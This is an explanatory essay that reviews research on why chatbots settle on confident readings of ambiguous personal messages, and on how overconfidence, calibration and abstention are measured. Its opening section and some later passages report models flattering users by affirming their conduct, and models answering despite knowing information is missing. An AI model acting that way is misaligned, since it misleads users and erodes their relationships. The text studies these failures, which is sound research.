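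The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper lists the models' rate as 48% higher. The models' rate would be about 87% if that means percentage points, but only about 58% if it means a relative increase.

Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then examined the consequences. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where the forum had judged the narrator at fault, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

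Participants who got the affirming replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. The 10% drop is about half a point on a seven-point scale, which is modest but perhaps large for a single conversation. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming replies.

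These figures compare agreement with disagreement, so they don't show how the effect of sycophancy compares with that of a neutral answer. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as mild approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have behaved well, and the model's disapproval may have led them to apologize unnecessarily. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem if one accepts the forum's verdicts.

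Two possible safeguards did little. A neutral, machine-like tone affected participants' judgements about as much as a warm one. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it swayed them just as much. Participants also rated the affirming replies as better, and described affirming models as "objective" or "fair" even when the models were only repeating the user's view. If the man's chatbot agrees that his partner is being unreasonable, he may well take this for an outside opinion, though its only information about her came from him.

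The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. The researchers suggest this may have made people less willing to make amends, because they had spent the conversation thinking about themselves.

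## Why do models settle on a reading when context is missing?

Anyone who reads "Fine. Do what you want." without its context has to consider what the context might have been. If the couple had been quarrelling, the sender was probably annoyed, and if they had been happily planning the weekend, she probably wasn't. The best available estimate is an average over the possible contexts, weighted by how likely each one is given the words:

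P(reading | words) = Σ P(reading | words, context) × P(context | words)

The bar means "given", and the sum runs over every possible context. Suppose there are only two (all these probabilities are invented). A quarrel has a probability of 0.7 and makes annoyance 0.9 likely, while relaxed planning has a probability of 0.3 and makes it 0.1 likely. Then

P(annoyed | words) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

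A reader who knows all these probabilities exactly is still wrong 34% of the time if she answers "annoyed". If she also knew the context, she would answer "annoyed" after a quarrel and "not annoyed" after relaxed planning, and would be wrong only 10% of the time. The other 24 percentage points of error come from the missing context, so she cannot remove them by interpreting the words better.

With the same numbers, a reader who wants to be right as often as possible ends up sounding too sure. Over many such messages, she does best by answering "annoyed" every time, which is right 66% of the time. Answering "annoyed" at random in 66% of cases, to match the odds, would be right only about 55% of the time. So someone who asks a chatbot ten times and gets "annoyed" each time may think the answer is nearly certain, when it has about a two-in-three chance of being right.

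Averaging is reasonable in itself, because a chatbot could simply report that annoyance is more likely than not. A model overcommits if it turns a 0.66 probability of annoyance into a flat "she's annoyed". It can also start from the wrong weights, because people may well write about quarrels online more often than about pleasant planning, and a model trained on that text could overestimate how often a message like this follows a quarrel. If the true probability of a quarrel were 0.2, the average probability of annoyance would be 0.26, and "she's annoyed" would be wrong 74% of the time.

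### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models answer without hedging partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while *abstention*, which means declining to choose an answer because the evidence doesn't support one, scores none. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

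They propose taking points away for mistakes and telling the model how many. The instructions would name a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points, while "I don't know" would still earn zero. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model that wants a high score should therefore answer only when its confidence is above the stated threshold. For the answer "annoyed", with p = 0.66:

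| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for "annoyed" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.66 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.36 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.40 | Abstain |

(The paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It guessed in all three attempts, giving a different wrong date each time.

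The mathematics is sound, and anyone can check how the tests are scored. But the claim that this scoring causes chatbots to overinterpret messages is still a conjecture. The argument isn't based on an experiment that trained the same model under both scoring rules. Outsiders also can't easily check what developers reward, because the reward functions of frontier reasoning models are undocumented, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes.

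Kalai and colleagues also leave ambiguity out of their definition of an error. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones doesn't count as an error, because nothing in the prompt shows that it is wrong. The same is true of the five-word message. But the argument about scoring requires only that the test-taker be unsure which answer the key contains, so it still applies to any social reasoning test that gives no credit for "cannot tell".

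The evidence that training can teach a model to abstain is stronger. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline unanswerable questions and then explain the problem. It matched or beat much larger models without this training, and among those models, the larger ones weren't consistently better at abstaining. So size and general training alone don't seem to teach a model to abstain. These results are consistent with the idea that ordinary scoring discourages abstention, but they don't show that it does.

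Without special training, a model may abstain only when it is very unsure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tended to abstain only if its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula above, that threshold would suit a test where a wrong answer loses about 0.63 points. If Gemma applied it to the invented message and was 66% confident, it would usually answer.

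Newer models don't always abstain more often. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### Rewards for sounding sure

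Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers they will like. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If these people dislike answers that express doubt, the chatbot will probably learn to avoid such answers.

There is good evidence that some reward models penalise doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human preference data, people also disliked doubt but didn't favour extra certainty. Models trained on preferences used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while models without that training did the opposite.

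Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same problem in five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art. The researchers compared answers such as "The answer is 12" (an invented example) with the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When both versions were wrong, all five models scored the blunt one higher, though a good reward model should favor the hedged one because it is less misleading. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

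The researchers then tried to remove the bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracting it. This reduced the bias in all five models. Afterwards, the models tended to score plain answers higher on questions where they had already ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where they had not. The models evidently had some information about when doubt was justified, but a general bias against hedging had masked it.

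The same kind of fix didn't work well for sycophancy, which is weak evidence that preferring decisive answers and preferring agreeable ones are separate problems. Yuan and colleagues' study of closure also suggested this.

Fein and colleagues used knowledge and mathematics questions, which have one right answer, and their reward models aren't necessarily like those behind commercial chatbots. A dislike of hedging alone also can't easily explain the chatbots' replies to personal questions, because most of the answers in Yuan and colleagues' study hedged while still favouring one conclusion. Perhaps human raters like a polite "maybe" in personal advice as long as the reply then tells them something definite, but nobody seems to have tested this.

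Preference training can also have the opposite effect. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) gave models unanswerable questions, such as what colour iPhone Einstein preferred. After preference training, hedging in a model's reply was a better sign that a question was unanswerable than before. The two findings are compatible, because training could make a model hedge less often overall but at more appropriate times.

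It is less clear that preference training rewards comforting interpretations. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated affirming replies as better, and if the people who compare answers for developers share this preference, their choices would teach a chatbot to say that the partner is probably fine with the trip. This is plausible, but the studies of reward models above didn't test it, because they compared certain and uncertain wordings of factual answers rather than kind and unkind interpretations of someone's message.

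### Intent that a model detects but doesn't use

Models may also detect a relevant cue in a message and still give a standard reply that ignores it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied this with users who share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. In one pair of messages, both end with the same words, saying that the user has finished a birdhouse and that it works now. Before that, one user says he is proud of it and the other asks for blunt criticism, so only the earlier part reveals what each user wants.

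Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote 60 such pairs, with eight phrasings of each intent. He then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the user's intent from the model's internal activity just before it replies. He tested the probe only on phrasings left out of its training. In each of six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the probe was right every time at the layer where it worked best. A classifier that used only the words in the message did no better than chance, so the probe wasn't just relying on particular words.

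Several controls support this interpretation:

| Test | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, six models | 100% | 46–48% |
| Both users make an explicit request (praise or criticism), four models | 96–100% | 69% |
| Users only hint at what they want, six models | 87–95% | 65% |
| Users want sympathy or practical help, and only hint at it, six models | 71–86% | 57% |

In the third test, for example, a user mentions that the object is a birthday present for his mother or is going in his portfolio. The probe also reached 99% on versions of two models that hadn't had any chat training, so the models had learned to detect the intent before that training.

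The models' replies were less reliable. When a user wanted recognition, three of the six models gave it without unrequested feedback only 57–65% of the time, and the other three 82–93% of the time. The results for the first three therefore clearly support Kwon's claim that models represent intent more reliably than they act on it, while the results for the other three support it more weakly.

Kwon then added the direction for "wants recognition" to a model's internal activity while it replied. In the smallest Qwen model, this raised the rate of suitable replies from 65% to 98%. None of 48 random directions of the same strength had as large an effect. But in two of the three models that Kwon checked, adding the direction also suppressed most of the criticism that other users had explicitly asked for. A clear instruction in the prompt worked about as well, at 93%, while a vague instruction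 to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 45%.

Kwon predicted before one test that the models that acted on intent would represent it in a way more closely aligned with the opening words of a suitable reply, but the results were inconclusive. He also switched off small components of a model one at a time, which didn't show where the intent got lost. For users who wanted sympathy or practical help, adding the learned direction changed the replies no more than adding random directions did.

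Comparing the probe with the replies is also a little unfair to the models, because the probe had labelled examples and only two options, while the models were not told that feedback would count as a failure. Kwon accepts that a gentle suggestion can be a good response to someone who wants recognition.

A bigger difficulty in applying Kwon's experiment here is that his messages contained evidence of what the user wanted. A user who calls the birdhouse a present for his mother has given a clue, and the model used it. "Fine. Do what you want." has no comparable clue, and the person whose intent is in question isn't in the conversation. So the experiment shows that a habit, in this case offering feedback, can override something the model has detected. A model might likewise detect that a message is ambiguous and interpret it anyway, but Kwon didn't test that. He also didn't measure how models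 replied before chat training, so it is unclear whether that training created the habit.

### Filling the gap with stereotypes

The causes so far concern how a model that gives annoyance a probability of 0.66 comes to answer "annoyed". Stereotypes can affect the probability. A reader who knows nothing about this couple has to use what is typical to estimate how likely a quarrel was, and may rely on beliefs about people like the sender. Suppose a chatbot raises its estimate of the probability of a quarrel from 0.7 to 0.8 (invented figures) when told that the sender is a woman. Its estimate for annoyance then rises from 0.66 to 0.74, although it has no new information about her day, mood or relationship.

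The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests for this with questions that lack the evidence needed to answer them. An invented item in the same style might describe a man and a woman arguing by text, followed by the question "Who was being unreasonable?" The options would be the man, the woman and "can't be determined", which is always the correct answer for these ambiguous items.

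*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for bias on such items. It multiplies the share of items where the model named someone by a measure of how unevenly it chose, and it simplifies to

bias = (stereotypical answers − anti-stereotypical answers) / all answers

Accuracy is a better measure than bias of whether a model settles a question it should leave open. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions with 70 "can't be determined", 24 stereotypical answers and 6 anti-stereotypical ones. Its bias is (24 − 6)/100, or 0.18. A model that always answers "can't be determined" has a bias of zero, but so does one that always names someone and splits its guesses evenly between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers, even though all its answers are wrong.

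*PBBQ* (2025), a Persian version of the test, reports accuracy on ambiguous items for several small open models:

| Model | Socio-economic status | Politics | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 56% | 57% | 96% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27% | 34% | 39% | 80% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 78% | 68% | 85% | 96% |

Qwen3-14B almost always chose "can't be determined" when a question about ethnicity had no answer, but it did so only about a quarter of the time when the question was about wealth and class. It is able to give this answer, so something about the topic must affect whether it does. Perhaps training has taught it to be careful about the best-known prejudices but not about all questions that give too little information.

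These figures show that the models guessed, but not how often their guesses followed a stereotype. They are also weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which are far larger. A model that picks "can't be determined" from a list might still offer an interpretation when a user asks an open question, because the question doesn't list that answer as an option.

A model can also stereotype a writer based on how a message is written. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models similar texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race. The models associated the writers of the African American English texts with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Those models, which included GPT-4, are now old, and they judged the writers' character and employment rather than what a message meant. Dialect could plausibly also make a terse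 text seem angrier, but the study doesn't show this.

In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) took 300 people's accounts of emotional experiences, hid words that gave the emotion away, and asked four models what the person felt. They then repeated the question, describing the person with 315 different combinations of age, gender and culture. The experience stayed the same, so any change in the answer came from the description. The researchers converted each answer into intensities for eight basic emotions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

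The descriptions changed the answers, but apparently not by much. Describing the person as coming from a Confucian culture lowered the intensity of anger in Llama 3 70B's answers by about 0.04. The paper's text also reports a fall of around 0.40 in emotional intensity for the same culture, but this is so much larger than the other figures that it may be a misplaced decimal point. Gender had even smaller effects, and their direction depended on the rest of the description. "Male" alone slightly lowered the model's estimate of anger, but slightly raised it when the description also included age and culture.

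A shift like this can be reasonable when a reader has no other information, since people from different cultures may react differently to the same event on average. Malik and colleagues found that the shifts broadly matched real differences between groups, with exceptions such as Confucian cultures. But their models identified the person's actual emotion only 12–18% of the time, and demographic details barely helped the models in Li and colleagues' study. If the man tells a chatbot that his partner is a 30-year-old woman, its answer may change slightly but probably won't be much more accurate.

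## How is unfounded confidence measured?

In the previous section's invented example, senders of messages like "Fine. Do what you want." are annoyed 66% of the time, so a chatbot that claims to be 95% sure of annoyance is too confident. To show this, a researcher has to find out how confident the chatbot is and how confident it should be, and both are harder to determine than they seem.

### Three things called confidence

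Testers take the *assigned probability* from the model's internal calculations. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, so a tester who asks "Is she annoyed, yes or no?" can look up the probability of "yes". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the model answers first, and the tester then looks up the probability it assigns to "True" when judging that answer. Open questions are harder to test this way because a model may split its probability between "annoyed", "irritated" and "upset", which makes it look less sure than it is.

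*Stated confidence* is a number the model writes on request, such as "80%". Anyone can get one from any chatbot, but the model generates it like any other text. The survey reports evidence that models imitate how people write about confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, however good their explanations were.

*Conveyed certainty* is how confident a statement sounds to a reader. For example, "she's clearly upset" conveys more certainty than "she may be upset". Researchers measure it by having people or another model score the wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) used three small models to rate sentences from 0 to 100 on how confident they sounded, regardless of whether they were true.

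A model's measured confidence can depend on whether the tester uses the probability it assigns to an answer, the percentage it states, or its wording. In a hypothetical case, a model might assign "yes" a probability of 0.97, state 80% confidence when asked, and write "she might be a little annoyed." The way a tester asks also matters. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that seemed to come from the user.

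### When somebody knows the answer

A model is well calibrated if its claims at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, its claims at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and so on. *Calibration error* measures how far it falls short. The tester sorts the claims into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of all claims) × |accuracy − average confidence|

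Suppose a chatbot infers the intent behind 100 messages, and the senders later say whether each inference was right (invented figures). The chatbot assigns 95% confidence to 60 inferences, and 42 of them (70%) are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40, and 24 of them (60%) are right. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the inferences. That is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15, all from the 95% group.

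Unfounded confidence can be detected only from a chatbot's record on many similar messages. Even if the man's partner turns out to be annoyed, the chatbot's "95%" may still have been unfounded.

Good calibration isn't enough, either. A chatbot that ignored the details and said "66% likely to be annoyed" every time would have a calibration error of zero, but it could never tell an annoyed sender from a sincere one. The *Brier score* also takes this into account. It is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. If annoyance is true in 66% of cases:

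| Confidence in "annoyed" | Score if she is | Score if she isn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

A model that assigns "annoyed" a probability of 0.95 and one that assigns it 0.66 are equally accurate, because both favour "annoyed" every time and are right 66% of the time. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are about 0.31 and 0.22 respectively. Even a model that assigns 0.50, which is almost uninformative, scores better than the one that assigns 0.95.

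Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, use a standard way to split the score into two parts. With a true probability p and a stated confidence c, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

For the overconfident model, this is 0.66 × 0.34 + 0.29², or 0.224 + 0.084. The 0.224 comes from the missing context and would fall to 0.09 for a reader who also knew whether the couple had been quarrelling. The 0.084 is the penalty for overconfidence.

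Most measurements of unfounded confidence use factual questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on difficult tests, but underconfident on easy ones. This may partly be because models adjust their confidence too little for difficulty. A model that reports 80% confidence on every question will be overconfident where it gets 55% right and underconfident where it gets 95% right. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues) fits this explanation, as it found that the confidence of three older models depended less on difficulty than people's does.

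Inferring the intent behind a five-word message without context is difficult, so these results suggest that models will be overconfident when they try. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this directly by comparing models' confidence in their interpretations of private messages with how often those interpretations match what the senders say they meant.

People who read models' answers may also be overconfident. A team led by cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate models' answers are (UC Irvine, 2025). In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), a model's input made people more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence.

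### Hedging words

Counting words like "maybe" and "probably" may not measure confidence reliably, because models may use them inconsistently, though the method is convenient in that it requires only the replies. A model might write "perhaps" when its confidence is high and "I think" when its confidence is low. If it always did so, readers could still learn what each phrase indicates.

Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether the hedges used by 13 models reliably reflect the models' confidence in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 11 sets of questions. They sampled extra answers to each question and counted how many contradicted a given sentence. If 2 of 10 did, they scored the model's confidence in that sentence as 0.8. For each hedge, they averaged this score over the sentences that contained it.

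A phrase's average confidence on one set of questions predicted the confidence behind individual sentences fairly well on new questions of the same kind, and less well on other kinds. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on different ones. Different hedges also had similar averages, so a model's choice between "probably" and "possibly" may be a poor guide to which claim has more confidence behind it.

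Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When the researchers left it out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one Qwen model and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For those models, the presence of a hedge was much more informative than the choice of hedge.

Training can also change how often a model hedges without changing what it knows. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as the main weakness of measures based on a model's stated confidence, which may reflect a learned style. Counting hedges also misses the false hedging described earlier, in which a model uses cautious words but still favours a single conclusion.

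### Comparison with the spread of human judgements

No one can calculate a Brier score for a message if the sender won't explain it or hadn't decided what she meant. One substitute is to ask many people how they read the message and compare the model's confidence with the split in their answers. In the invented poll from the opening section, 62% of strangers read the message as annoyed, 20% as indifferent and 18% as sincere. If a model gives these readings probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, its confidence in annoyance is 33 percentage points higher than the share of strangers who chose it.

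Such a poll measures social meaning better than intent (see the opening section). If most people who send such messages were sincere, a model that matched the poll perfectly would still be overconfident that the sender was annoyed.

Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, used human judgements in this way to test how strongly models react to a small change in wording. The human data came from 371 people who read short dialogues. In one, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen and an insurance agent asks what it cost. Jamie answers either "$500" or "about $500". In another version, a friend who might buy a bicycle asks instead. People rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on six traits, such as competence and likeability.

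They generally rated speakers who gave exact figures as more competent, knowledgeable, well prepared, helpful and pedantic. For competence and four other traits, exactness made a bigger difference when the situation called for it, as with the insurer. Mühlenbernd asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same ratings, ten times each, and checked whether the models reproduced these ten effects.

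All three models got the direction of every effect right, with every prompt. The strength of the effects was another matter. To measure it, Mühlenbernd divided the size of each effect in the model by its size in people. If "about" lowers a speaker's competence rating by 1 point among people and by 2.5 points in a model (invented figures), the ratio is 2.5, which is 1.5 away from a perfect match. The table shows the average distance over the ten effects, where 0 would be perfect:

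| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as people | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Plus an example of weighing the wording against alternatives | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| Plus a request to consider the speaker's knowledge and motives | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Both additions | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Gemini exaggerated the most, with some effects two to three times as strong as in people, or stronger. Asking it to consider the speaker's knowledge and motives helped a lot, and this also helped Claude. The example about alternative wordings made both worse overall. Only combining the request with the example improved every measure of strength for every model, though this helped Gemini less than the request alone.

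Mühlenbernd suggests that the request about motives works by directing the model to its uncertainty about the speaker. A simpler explanation is that the request also included instructions not to assume a single motive and to give a "balanced" evaluation, which may have pulled ratings towards the middle of the scale. This would help models that exaggerate but do little for one that doesn't, which is consistent with the result for GPT-4o mini, which mostly didn't exaggerate and barely changed. Prompting models only for balance would show which explanation is right.

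The measure also treats the two kinds of error unequally. A model that ignores "about" has a ratio of 0, which is at most 1 away from a match, while a model that exaggerates can be any distance away.

Another limitation is that Mühlenbernd compared averages but not the spread of individual ratings. The published errors imply that individual people typically differed from their group's average by about 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. The averages for GPT-4o mini and Claude typically differed from the human averages by less than that (about 0.8 points), and Gemini's by about the same amount. So a model could match the human average exactly and still be wrong about what a particular listener thinks of Jamie.

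Other kinds of social judgement may have the same problem. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models showed a stronger bias than people did when judging competence from faces.

### People who are unsure themselves

The sender may not be sure what she feels, and a good reader would allow for that. Sicilia and Alikhani tested whether models can predict another person's uncertainty from a conversation, using negotiations over camping supplies, video calls between strangers and exchanges with a booking service. In the calls, for example, participants had privately rated how much they liked each other, and eight models predicted how certain a participant was of liking the other.

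At first, the models' predictions were off by 45 percentage points on average, much worse than if they had always guessed the average person. In one call, a participant responded to the other's stories with "wow" and "mhm", perhaps only out of politeness. Llama 3.1 70B estimated her certainty of liking him at 90%, while the figure based on her rating was 27%.

Adjusting the predictions with 100 examples halved the error to 22 points. The best model, GPT-4o, then explained about 7% of the differences between people in the booking conversations, where guessing the average would explain 0%. In the calls between strangers, the models explained 0.5% on average. Predicting someone's uncertainty from conversation is evidently hard for people too. They explained 2.7% in those calls, and they appear to have been the conversation partners, who could hear and see the person they were judging.

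The best result may overstate the models' ability, because users in the booking data didn't rate their own satisfaction. Instead, outside readers guessed how satisfied each user was, and the researchers averaged their guesses. In the negotiations, where people reported their own satisfaction, no model explained more than 4%.

These ratings also may not measure uncertainty. The researchers converted them into percentages by asking whether someone liked the other person "more than would occur by chance". But someone who gives a stranger 4 out of 7 may be certain that she likes him a moderate amount. If so, the models' task was partly to predict how strong her feelings were.

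Sicilia and Alikhani also looked at the gap between a person's confidence and the truth. If a man is 80% sure that a woman likes him and the true figure is 30%, he is 50 points too confident. This gap varied widely among real participants, but the models' predictions of it clustered around zero, as though people's beliefs about each other were usually correct. If the man asked a chatbot that made the same error whether he and the woman understood each other, it might assume that they did.

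### Agreement across samples and between models

A tester can also ask a model the same question many times and see how often the answer changes. Liu and Cohan estimated confidence this way, which requires no answer key. However, MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that repetition measures the model's confidence in itself, and a model can be confidently wrong. For example, a model that always answers "annoyed" to the five-word message would score 100% on this measure, though it is right only 66% of the time.

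Asking several different models seems safer, and it would be if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose annoyance is as common as not, and five models each have a 66% chance of reading a message correctly. If their errors were independent and all five said "annoyed", the chance that they were right would be

0.66⁵ / (0.66⁵ + 0.34⁵) ≈ 0.96

If all five models always made the same mistakes, their agreement would add no evidence, and the chance would still be 66%. Models that read the same five words are much closer to this case. Even five perfect readers would all answer "annoyed" and be wrong whenever the missing context showed otherwise.

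Models trained in similar ways can also share mistakes that are unrelated to context. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, a study of exam questions, found that two systems gave the same wrong answers and concluded that models' errors are systematic rather than random.

### Tests of abstention

Another approach is to give a model questions it can't answer and see whether it declines. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 unanswerable ones. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. Some sets use ordinary maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The test also includes the original, answerable versions, so a model can't do well by refusing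 everything.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason at length did 24% worse on average than the versions without that training, and they often invented the missing facts. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that a model missing such facts answers a different question from the one the user asked. For instance, a user asks what a partner's message meant, and the model answers what it would mean if the couple had just quarrelled.

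The models in AbstentionBench are now old, but later studies have found similar problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models again did worse than their ordinary versions.

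Gu and colleagues also had another model read the reasoning before each answer to check whether it identified the missing information. After extra training on such questions, one Qwen model identified the missing information 78% of the time but abstained only 64% of the time, so on at least 14% of the questions it identified the gap and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that models represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. An abstention score alone can't distinguish these cases from ones where the model fails to detect the problem.

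These tests have two weaknesses when the question is about what someone meant. The first is how they define abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstaining if it communicates "uncertainty or caveats", and they use a small model to classify the replies. Its classifications matched human labels 88% of the time. A reply that says "it's hard to be sure" and then explains at length that the partner feels abandoned could well count as abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) avoids this problem for its own model, which abstains with a fixed phrase, "I don't know", that a program can detect, but ordinary chatbots don't use a fixed phrase.

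The other weakness is that the tests sort questions into answerable and unanswerable. Gu and colleagues call a question answerable only if the information supports exactly one answer. By that rule, almost no question about what someone meant is answerable, even when the story includes a clue such as a slammed door. A test of social interpretation would need a threshold for how likely a reading must be before a model should give it.

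### Checking each claim against the user's report

A tester can also ignore confidence and check what a reply is based on. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to split an answer into assertions and compare each with other answers from the same model. A tester could use the same method to compare each assertion with what the user reported, though it is unclear whether anyone has tried this with accounts of personal encounters.

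Suppose the man gives the chatbot the message and says he had asked about a weekend away. The chatbot might reply, "You asked about going away, and she answered briefly. You've been spending a lot of time with your friends lately, so she feels neglected and wants you to offer to stay."

| Claim | In the user's report? |
|---|---|
| He asked about going away | Yes |
| She answered briefly | Yes |
| He has spent a lot of time with friends lately | No |
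| She feels neglected | No |
| She wants him to offer to stay | No |

Two of the five claims have support. The check is most useful for the third claim, because the chatbot made up a fact about the man's life and used it to explain his partner's feelings. He could easily miss this if the fact sounded right.

The check is less useful for the last two claims. A report of someone's behaviour almost never includes their intent, so even good interpretations will lack direct support. A tester would have to judge whether the reported facts make an interpretation likely, which brings back the original problem. A reply that only repeats the user's words would get a perfect score. If the man says his partner was "being cold", a chatbot that repeats this passes, although it has heard only his side.

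### Asking again

When a user repeats a question without adding anything about the sender, the model's estimate of the probability that the sender is annoyed should stay the same. Any rise in its certainty is unfounded, even if nobody knows what the sender meant. MentalLoom, the set of repeated conversations described earlier, comes close to this test, but its users changed the question after the first turn. A cleaner version would ask for a probability in the same words each time, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the model's earlier estimates couldn't influence later ones.

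The test detects only changes in confidence. A model whose confidence is 95% at both the start and the end passes, and so does a model with two biases that cancel out. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports two such biases in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, which made them less likely to change it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed with it.

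Suppose a chatbot gives annoyance a probability of 0.66, and the man then mentions the opinion of a friend who is right about such messages 70% of the time. If the friend agrees, the chatbot should multiply the odds by 7/3, which raises the probability to 0.82. If she disagrees, it should divide the odds by 7/3, which lowers the probability to 0.45. With the second bias, a model's probability would fall well below 0.45 when she disagreed, without a matching rise when she agreed.

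The two biases could explain why a chatbot can seem stubborn when a user only repeats a question but give in as soon as the user objects. They also suggest running the repeat-question test twice, once with a user who only asks again and once with one who objects without giving a reason. The chatbot's certainty should stay the same in both runs.

Testers can also look for confidence levels that can't all be justified. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates between pairs of models and had each model privately rate its chance of winning after every round. Only one side can win, so if both put their chances at 75%, at least one is overconfident. The tester can tell this without knowing which side argued better.

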